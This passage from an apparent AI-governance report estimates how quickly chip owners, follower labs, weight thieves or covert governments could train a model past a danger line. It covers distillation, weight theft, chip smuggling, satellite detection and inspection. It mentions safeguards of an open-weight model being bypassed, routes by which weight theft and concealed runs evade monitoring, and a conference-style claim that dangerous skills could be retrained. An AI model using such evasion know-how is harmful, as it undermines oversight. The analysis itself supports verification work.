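A training run that takes a month on 100,000 H100e therefore becomes a project of four to ten months if the owner has to repeat the research. The calculation probably overstates the time for a single model, because a year's experiments serve several models and some experiments produce nothing useful. It can also understate the time, especially on a very large cluster, because researchers have to read the results of one experiment before they can design the next. At OpenAI's ratio, Colossus 2 would need only three weeks of computing to support a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but no new team could design and interpret the experiments that quickly.

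Followers should need fewer experiments, since they already know that some things work. Of the two followers, only MiniMax fits this idea, though its figure depends heavily on one group of video models, without which its share would be about 12 per cent. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and neither xAI nor Meta has published its split.

### Faults, buildings and power

New software causes delays even at an experienced company. In mid-September 2026, Musk said that Grok 4.8 would finish training that week on an entirely new set of programs (IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026)). Eight weeks later it had only just entered reinforcement learning. xAI had replaced two widely used software packages, JAX and SGLang, with its own code, and Musk named this rewrite as one reason for the delay (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning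 Before Limited Rollout* (2026)). The team had also extensively revised its fine-tuning data. xAI chose to rewrite its software, but an owner without experience would be running all its software for the first time.

New hardware can be just as troublesome. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months after delivery. One to three months seems a fair allowance for such problems, on top of the extra time the formula already includes for low utilisation.

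Construction time varies much more. Developers quoted xAI 18 to 24 months for a new data centre, but it had Colossus running in 122 days. It started from an existing building and got the local chamber of commerce to speed up approvals. The site had only 15 megawatts of power at first, enough for about 10,000 H100s, so xAI leased generators. It also leased a quarter of all the mobile cooling equipment in the United States. This suggests the method has a limit, because an owner trying to house a million chips could not lease ten times as much cooling equipment.

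When a company is adding to its stock of chips, some will be waiting to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 68 per cent of the chips Meta owned were running at the end of 2024 and 74 per cent a year later. An inspector who counted purchases would have overestimated the number of chips Meta could use immediately by more than a third.

### Which delays add up

Many of these jobs can overlap, as when xAI built Colossus while its researchers worked on rented chips. The experiments are part of the work on methods, so adding their times together would count the same months twice. The table gives rough estimates for an owner who has the chips and little else.

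| Bottleneck | Delay | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting experienced staff | 2–6 months | Construction |
| Methods, including experiments | 6–9 months | Construction and data |
| Data and environments | 3–6 months | Construction and methods |
| Faults in software and hardware | 1–3 months | Little else, at full scale |
| Buildings and power | 4 months at best, often 18–24 | Everything except the largest runs |

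Since the staff have to arrive before they can work on methods or data, the total is roughly

**the longer of construction and (staff + the longer of methods and data) + faults + training**

In the earlier example, training a 10²⁶ FLOP model on 100,000 H100e took about four months, including reinforcement learning and testing. On that basis, an owner who builds as fast as xAI needs 13 to 22 months. An owner who builds at the normal speed needs 23 to 31 months, because construction becomes the slowest part. If all the delays ran one after another, even the faster builder would need 20 to 32 months.

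Meta's 16 months and xAI's 19 both fall in the range for a fast builder. Several inputs to that range came from Meta's record, so Meta's agreement with it is weak evidence. xAI is a better check, though its founders' experience saved it time that a true beginner would need. In either case, the chip count determines only the four months of training, which is between a fifth and a third of the interval.

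The estimate assumes that the owner can run experiments before its building is ready. A company can rent chips for this, as xAI did. A government hiding its project might not risk renting chips, and if its own were still in crates, much of the work on methods would have to wait until the building was finished.

### What a government could speed up

A government with frontier companies on its territory could remove most of these delays by merging the companies or conscripting their staff. A merger would combine their staff, unpublished methods, past experimental results and training data. If the US government ordered a leading developer's researchers to work on Colossus 2, the project would start with their expertise as well as the chips. The interval could fall from more than a year to the few months an experienced developer needs, plus the time taken to reorganise.

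Reorganisation takes time even when everyone is willing. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 and released the first Gemini models that December. At Meta, according to Fortune, staff felt "whiplashed" as Zuckerberg and Wang rebuilt the team. Conscripts would have less reason to cooperate, and their managers would struggle to tell deliberate slowness from a difficult problem. Two companies may also use different chips and software, so some programs would need rewriting, which would cause delays like those of Grok 4.8.

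None of this helps a government that has bought chips but has no frontier developer to take over. Such a government could still shorten construction by overriding planning rules and requisitioning generators. But once construction takes about a year instead of the usual 18 to 24 months, getting the staff and methods ready takes longer than building, so speeding up construction further saves little.

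AI research agents directly reduce the need for people. They are most useful for programming and debugging, where changes can be tested, and they can also write and check reinforcement-learning environments. An inexperienced chip owner can rent such agents from the leading companies unless those companies cut off access. The agents have shortened this work, but it still takes time. Musk said in June 2026 that xAI's internal coding system was becoming more effective, yet the rewrite for Grok 4.8 still contributed to a delay that autumn.

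Agents help much less with construction or with experiments that need a lot of computing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that a leading company that had automated its research would give about 35 per cent of its computing to experiments and 20 per cent to generating training data. This is only a forecast, but its reasoning is sensible: when researchers are no longer scarce, the number of experiments depends on the number of chips. If so, as agents improve, chip counts will become a better guide to breakout times, and those times will get shorter.

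### Companies that had nothing to hide

xAI and Meta were also chasing a moving target. An owner trying to cross a fixed danger line has an easier task. xAI trails its rivals in late 2026, but if the line had been the frontier of February 2025, it would have crossed it with Grok 3 and every later model would have taken it further past.

On the other hand, secrecy would presumably make a covert project take longer than the 13 to 22 months estimated here, though no public case shows how much longer. xAI and Meta faced no inspections, could hire anyone willing to join, and could openly buy chips and data and install generators. A covert project could not recruit through public appeals or spend $14.3 billion on a well-known supplier, and it might have to do without rented chips and foreign staff.

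Openness also made the preparations easy to see. Meta's hiring and its purchase of the Scale AI stake were in the news more than a year before Muse Wonder. Other governments would have had a long response window if they had treated those events as a warning. Even so, Meta's progress surprised people who follow the industry. Bill Nguyen, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, told Forlini that the company had caught up "way faster than I thought".

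## DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories: how borrowed knowledge shortens the interval

xAI and Meta had plenty of chips and had to find the methods. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had capable researchers but far fewer chips than the American leaders, and it still came within months of them. It did so partly through its own research and partly with knowledge that other companies had paid for. Anyone who can borrow in the same way will reach a given danger line sooner than the xAI and Meta cases suggest.

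### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, a month later, R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours for V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek, gives those for R1. DeepSeek trained both models on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Both papers assume a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

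| | V3 | R1, starting from V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 | 512 |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | 147,000 |
| Time | 57 days | About 12 days |
| Cost | $5.576 million | $294,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the 100,000 H100e of the earlier example could do in less than a day. Training GPT-4 took over six times as much computation, but GPT-4 scores lower on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Much of the reduction came from a design that uses only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion weights for any one token. It did not come from unusually high chip utilization, since each chip did about 330 trillion useful operations a second, a third of its 16-bit rating.

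The $5.6 million is the rental price of the final run. DeepSeek says this figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments, and it also excludes salaries. If final runs made up between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of DeepSeek's research computing, as Denain and Wu estimated for three other companies, computing for the whole program cost about $25 million to $58 million. R1's $294,000 is even easier to misread, because it excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 started from.

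### Measuring the lag

V3, R1 and most other leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. The strongest of these in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured its lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. He defined the lag as the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high to the day Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public.

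| Model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months.

Other methods give longer lags. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. The test is lenient because the open-weight model counts as level if it scores higher in just 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If it must score higher outright, the average rises to six months.

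Developers also train towards well-known public tests, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. V4 was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which were unpublished. It scored 97 per cent in a mathematics contest where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI belongs to a rival government, though it committed to its tests before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern, with lags of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

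The lag also varies between skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 also failed to take control of the target in any of 41 tasks based on browser flaws, while the best models averaged 20. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* compared the leading models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

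Three to eight months seems a fair range for planning. But these estimates are all what *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* would call backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago a leader had the follower's present ability. A response window depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability, which nobody can measure until it has happened.

### How knowledge reaches a follower

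Published papers are the easiest source to borrow from, but even a bare announcement can help. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had published little about how o1 worked, but they at least knew that the approach was worth the effort. The 130-day lag for DeepSeek's R1 is measured from the day OpenAI released a preview of o1.

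Chinese laboratories also learn from one another. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee that Z.ai and others had adopted a DeepSeek technique that reduces the computation needed to process long texts (Chan, 2026).

Researchers who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed. Epoch AI doubts that this helps Chinese companies more than American ones. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

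Some people steal methods outright. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower can do this with a model it has downloaded or with one it can only question over the internet. DeepSeek gave a demonstration by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers:

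| Model | Weights used per token | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's skill on MATH, a set of competition problems, but got less than half of R1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make training several times cheaper for a broad set of abilities, and far cheaper still for a narrow one. If the danger line is a narrow skill, distillation could shorten breakout time by more than general test scores suggest.

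### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls the practice "systematic industrial espionage" and argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through distillation and through American chips that they smuggle or use abroad. It says America might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if the US government closed both routes. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this explanation.

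DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge, which concerned OpenAI's models, but its answer did not mention Claude. Guo and colleagues wrote that they had not deliberately trained V3's base model on the output of OpenAI models, but that the web pages they used contained many answers written by those models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

Chan considers the campaigns serious but thinks they cannot fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories. In his view, distillation improves a model only to a limited extent, and American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese papers as genuine. Epoch AI adds that good reasoning models usually need large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build the training tasks and pay for the computing.

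Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. If the other companies' exchanges were equally long, Moonshot would have obtained 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek 1.2 billion. About 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. MiniMax and probably Moonshot therefore had enough material to make a real difference, while the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek look too few to explain much of its progress. However, Anthropic could count only exchanges from accounts it detected, and even a few well-chosen exchanges can be valuable, for instance if Claude grades another model's work.

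The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than in general tests. That is plausible, since a model cannot learn much from answers its teacher refuses to give. But the weakness may have been short-lived. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro excels at software-security work, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

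### Released weights set a floor

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Anyone with enough chips to run the model can then start from it, regardless of their own experience, and each stronger release raises that starting point.

Models that anyone can download already have some dangerous abilities. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that GLM-5.3 had similar strengths and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working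 attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. If the danger line were the ability to build such attacks, anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 would have crossed it without a training run.

To reach a line further on, the follower has to continue training, which can take little compute. Training R1 from V3 took about a twentieth of the chip-hours used to train V3. Newer models get far more reinforcement learning, but they can still improve quickly. Moonshot launched K3 and K3.1 Pro 99 days apart, and Maier explains that they have the same base and differ mainly in this later training.

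K3's weights have been public since July, so another owner of chips could try the same thing. If it spends two to six months hiring staff, matches Moonshot's about three months of further training, and loses one to three months to faults, it would need 6 to 12 months, provided its buildings are ready. The earlier estimate for an owner with chips and little else was 13 to 22 months. The shorter estimate is optimistic because Moonshot already had the training tasks and knew how to use them.

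A developer can weaken a dangerous skill before publishing a model, as Moonshot did, but a capable chip owner may be able to train the skill back in. A developer can also stop publishing, and Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. That would slow improvement in the models anyone can obtain, but those already published would remain available.

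### Stolen weights

A thief could start from a frontier model, or from one that its developer considers too dangerous to release. Moonshot AI's page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a model of that size takes up 2.8 terabytes, which someone could copy in under 40 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection or in about six hours over a 1-gigabit one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so five servers with eight chips each could hold and run the model.

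If the stolen model is already past the danger line, breakout takes as long as getting the model running. That might take hours if the model resembles a known design, or weeks if the thief has to write new software for it. Further training to remove its safeguards might add days. If the model is still short of the line, the thief still has to do the remaining training, as Moonshot did with K3, but without the original developer's data, tools or staff.

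Theft also defeats most of the monitoring that works for a large training run. Forty chips use too little power for a satellite to detect, and no inspector could treat every owner of forty chips as a suspect. The thief would need many more chips to run thousands of copies at once, but their use would look like an ordinary commercial service. The best chance of warning is therefore at the developer's own data centre, before or during the theft.

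*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws, and judged that companies could not yet protect them against the most capable states. Weights have also leaked without a sophisticated attack. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model on a public forum, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers.

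### Can a follower get ahead?

Epoch AI argues that copying can bring a laboratory close to the leaders but not past them. Even if a follower learned a rival's methods on the day of a release, it might need three months to train a model with them, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. To overtake the rival, the follower needs better methods of its own or more computing power. The record up to the end of 2025 fits this argument. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models were four to 14 months behind.

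In 2026 the evidence became more mixed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that K3 had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general ranking of text models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that K3's successor scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. On that measure a follower had passed OpenAI and Google, two of the three leading American developers, though this was one index and the American companies may have had stronger unreleased models.

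Moonshot probably could not have done this by copying alone. Chinese laboratories have also developed useful methods of their own, such as GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning from DeepSeek. In Moonshot's experiments, a new way of connecting a model's layers matched a standard design with 20 per cent less training compute. That gain is useful but small compared with a tenfold difference in computing budgets.

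Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete, but estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would take the lead in about 11 months. It would be unwise to rely on this projection, because some of the open models' speed comes from copying and would disappear as they drew level. Chinese laboratories also have fewer chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

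The claim that followers can only follow is therefore roughly right about borrowed knowledge, but laboratories that borrow also do their own research, and they start it from a higher level. If a leading model has already crossed the danger line, a follower can borrow most of what it needs to cross it too. If no model has, borrowing speeds the follower's progress only up to the leaders' level, and it has to discover the rest itself. A pause in development would stop the leaders from advancing while followers kept learning from what the leaders had already released. Gan's model formally represents this process as diffusion.

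## Smuggled chips and unlisted data centres: how well outsiders can measure a stock

Borrowed knowledge is only useful to someone with chips, and nobody outside China knows how many chips its laboratories can use, which is an input to the breakout formula. The owner of a declared cluster supplies that number, but outsiders have to estimate how many chips have been smuggled or sit in unlisted data centres from court cases, customs records and satellite images.

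### Counting smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity, and slightly more than xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's stock.

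Smuggled chips leave the legal supply chain and are then sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the quantity smuggled at both points. For the first estimate, it listed court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 in which chips had allegedly been diverted or gone missing. The chips in these cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100e.

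Some of these chips may never have reached China, and other smugglers were probably never caught. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much each correction matters:

1. Prosecutors state outright only that $510 million of the Supermicro servers arrived, but other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half did. For Megaspeed, anything from none to all of the missing chips is possible. Taking the midpoint for each case, and adding about 30,000 H100e from the smaller cases, gives 191,000.
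2. If the allegations are 80 per cent accurate, that falls to 153,000.
3. If investigators and journalists have found 25 per cent of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000.

The full model draws each uncertain input at random many times, and its median for this line of evidence is 530,000. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate used in the last step. A rate of 80 per cent would give a total of 190,000 and a rate of 10 per cent would give 1.5 million, which is close to the published range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate, so Epoch AI made an educated guess, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it puts detection at 25 and 33 per cent respectively. It also argues, sensibly, that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments, which should make chip smuggling easier to detect than some other illegal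 trades.

The second estimate multiplies the number of chip dealers in China by what each sells in a year. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100. The model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for each dealer, with a higher ceiling for a few months in 2025 when the trade boomed. It then adds about a fifth for chips that bypass the dealers. The median is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

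The two medians are close, but some of the same cases appear in both estimates. Epoch AI combined the estimates by averaging random draws from each. This narrows the range, which is justified if the errors are independent. If both estimates are wrong for the same reason, such as patchy press coverage, the real range is wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Agreement with other studies adds less support than it seems to, because the estimates rely partly on the same source. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later used that figure as the starting point for a cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100e, and Epoch AI also took much of its dealer calculation from CNAS.

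Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap would buy about 180,000 H100e, though some of the servers may not contain AI chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 suspicious shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found 56 restricted chips in six months of purchasing records from Chinese universities and research institutes. These quantities confirm that the routes exist, but are too small to reveal much about the total.

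The estimate is also almost a year old. Epoch AI thinks smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents a year. Since then, investigators have disrupted several large operations, and the United States has approved sales of some powerful chips to China, which should reduce demand for smuggled ones. Nobody has published a comparable figure for 2026.

### What the range does to breakout time

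The table assumes that a covert project has all the smuggled chips in one place and an experienced team. As before, freeing chips, trial runs and testing take 36 days, and reinforcement learning takes twice as long as the main run. The table also assumes that other states need four months to respond.

| Smuggled stock | Main run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Whole project | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 101 days | 339 days | 219 days |
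| 660,000 H100e | 44 days | 169 days | 49 days |
| 1.6 million H100e | 18 days | 91 days | None |

The same evidence is consistent with a government having anywhere from seven months to no time to detect the project. A government that planned around the median would expect to have seven weeks, but it would be too late from the start if the true stock were near the top of the range.

For a main run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the uncertainty hardly matters, because the whole project would take 66, 49 or 41 days depending on the estimate, and a four-month response would be far too slow for any of them. It also matters less if a country uses every chip it has. China had roughly 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025, and smuggled chips brought its total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, less than a twofold range. The fivefold range for smuggled chips becomes important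 under an agreement with good inspections, because inspectors would be watching the declared chips and only the smuggled ones would be free for a secret run.

### Why scattered chips are worth less

No single buyer is known to have close to 660,000 H100e. Many dealers sold dozens of chips a month. One told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. A buyer with 2,000 H100s would need about four years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about two months, as DeepSeek did with a similar number of chips.

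The Supermicro and Megaspeed chips might be more concentrated, because tens of thousands allegedly went through each company. But prosecutors say the Supermicro servers went on to China through a network of brokers, and the public evidence does not show whether one owner ended up with a large share.

To pool the chips, a government would have to find the owners, some of whom bought through shell companies, then move the machines and connect them with fast networking equipment. The stock also mixes older A100s, H100s and newer B200s. In a shared training step, the faster chips sit idle until the slower ones finish, unless engineers divide the work to suit each type. If the government could gather only a fifth of the median stock, or 132,000 H100e, the main run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 220 days instead of 44. The remaining chips could still run experiments and reinforcement-learning attempts,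 which would shorten the work around the main run but not the run itself.

Pooling the chips at one site would also make them easier to see. At Colossus 2's rate of 845 watts per H100e, the median stock would need about 560 megawatts, or about a gigawatt if it were all H100s. That much demand would be hard to notice in national electricity figures, since China added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). A single site that size would be much easier to notice from above.

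### Finding and sizing a data centre

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find such sites. They usually start with a news story, company announcement or planning document that names a town or county. They then search free, low-resolution satellite images for large areas of recently cleared land, and buy sharper images of the likely places. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found large buildings on newly cleared land there and recognised the design from an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

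A data centre looks rather like a warehouse, but it usually also has rows of cooling units with large fans, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American companies normally need a local permit for them, and the application often lists how many there are and how powerful they are.

The cooling equipment gives an estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

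**computing power in watts = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Its model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which was almost exactly consistent with the water flow stated in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates depend on identifying the equipment correctly. The researchers once got 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

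Converting power to computing capacity can introduce a larger error, because the result depends on the type of chip, which nobody can see from above. Epoch AI usually infers the type from the owner and the date the building opened. The Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia uses about 170 megawatts for computing, which gives 81,000 H100e if it contains Huawei's chips, but would give about 200,000 if its chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2. The inference is probably sound for a site that Huawei owns, but much less reliable for a building full of smuggled chips.

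The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what images add to companies' statements. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork did not near completion until around August. At xAI's first Colossus site, the study estimated the capacity of a new substation by comparing its size with that of one known to supply about 150 megawatts, and the local utility's figures matched the estimate.

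Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 also showed xAI breaking its permit terms at Colossus, with 35 temporary gas turbines on site when it had permission for 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra ones, and 12 were visible that October.

These are checks on known sites. According to the study, satellite images are much better for following construction than for finding unknown data centres or monitoring activity inside them. Even at Colossus, which is unusually well documented, estimates based on cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

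### What the maps leave out

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its map covered 46 per cent of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. A year earlier, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* had reported coverage of 15 per cent. The quick rise suggests that many sites are missing because researchers have yet to get to them, not because they are secret.

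Coverage is probably much worse in the countries where secret sites would matter most. The map mainly shows data centres in the United States, where many permits are online. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, and left China out of a chart of planned expansion because they had too little information.

Researchers are also more likely to miss data centres under 100 megawatts, which are small only by frontier standards. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 118,000 H100e and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 25 days. A smaller data centre may occupy part of an existing office or industrial building, with none of the usual signs outside. Some larger ones are also hard to assess, such as those built to Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious external fans even though one building can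 hold tens of thousands of the company's chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

Even a complete map would not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI notes that most leading developers do not own the chips they train on, and rental contracts are often secret. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

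Chinese companies can generally rent chips abroad legally, so the smuggling estimate leaves those chips out, and a count of chips inside China would miss them too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for "know your customer" rules or something similar, so that the US government can learn how Chinese users get computing power and what they do with it. Banks already follow such rules to identify their customers. But a shell company could still rent chips for someone else, so the rules would only work if cloud providers checked who was behind each account.

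### Counting chips and checking where they are

An alternative to looking for buildings is to track the chips themselves. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government keep a registry of AI chips, using manufacturers' sales information. Customs officers could add to it. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his country to monitor every arriving shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

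A registry goes out of date when someone moves a chip without reporting it. Buyers can also pass an inspection and resell the chips later. Nvidia sent staff to check the installation of one $120 million order because of its size, yet Epoch AI lists those chips among alleged smuggling cases.

Location checks could help with this. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks for AI chips, but Congress had not passed it when the Institute for Progress reviewed the options in August 2026. A chip that stops replying may be in a secret data centre, or it may be broken or switched off, so inspectors would still need to visit. A registry that started now would also not account for chips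 that smugglers have already moved. Inspectors returning to Iran would face a similar problem, because they would have to account for uranium they last saw in June 2025.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's job into two parts. The first is to check declared uses of computing, confirming that owners describe their large training runs truthfully and that those runs follow the rules. The second is to make sure there are no large undeclared uses, either on declared clusters alongside the declared work or on undeclared chips, which could be in a secret building or spread across many places under one owner.

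A sensible cheat would choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of secret runs at declared sites but find only 30 per cent of secret sites, the cheat would build a secret site. The chance of detection would be about 30 per cent, however good the inspections were elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job. Three are technical:

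- **Security features on the chips.** The chips would keep signed records of what they ran. They might also refuse to work without a regular licence, which would make them useless at a secret site.
- **Network taps.** Devices that both sides trust would copy the traffic between chips and check that it matched the declared work.
- **Sensors.** Power meters, for example, would show how much work a cluster was doing. Separate trusted computers would repeat small samples of the declared training to see whether they got the same results.

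The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep it secret.

The technical layers all have serious problems. Nvidia and other companies already build some security features into their chips, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the current features would withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high official certification. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

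The same percentage error in sensor measurements leaves more computing unaccounted for in a larger cluster, so a level of accuracy that would be excellent for a small cluster could leave a dangerous run undetected in a very large one. Suppose power meters and sample checks can account for Colossus 2's work to within 5 per cent. The unexplained remainder could be as much as 74,000 H100e, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 40 days.

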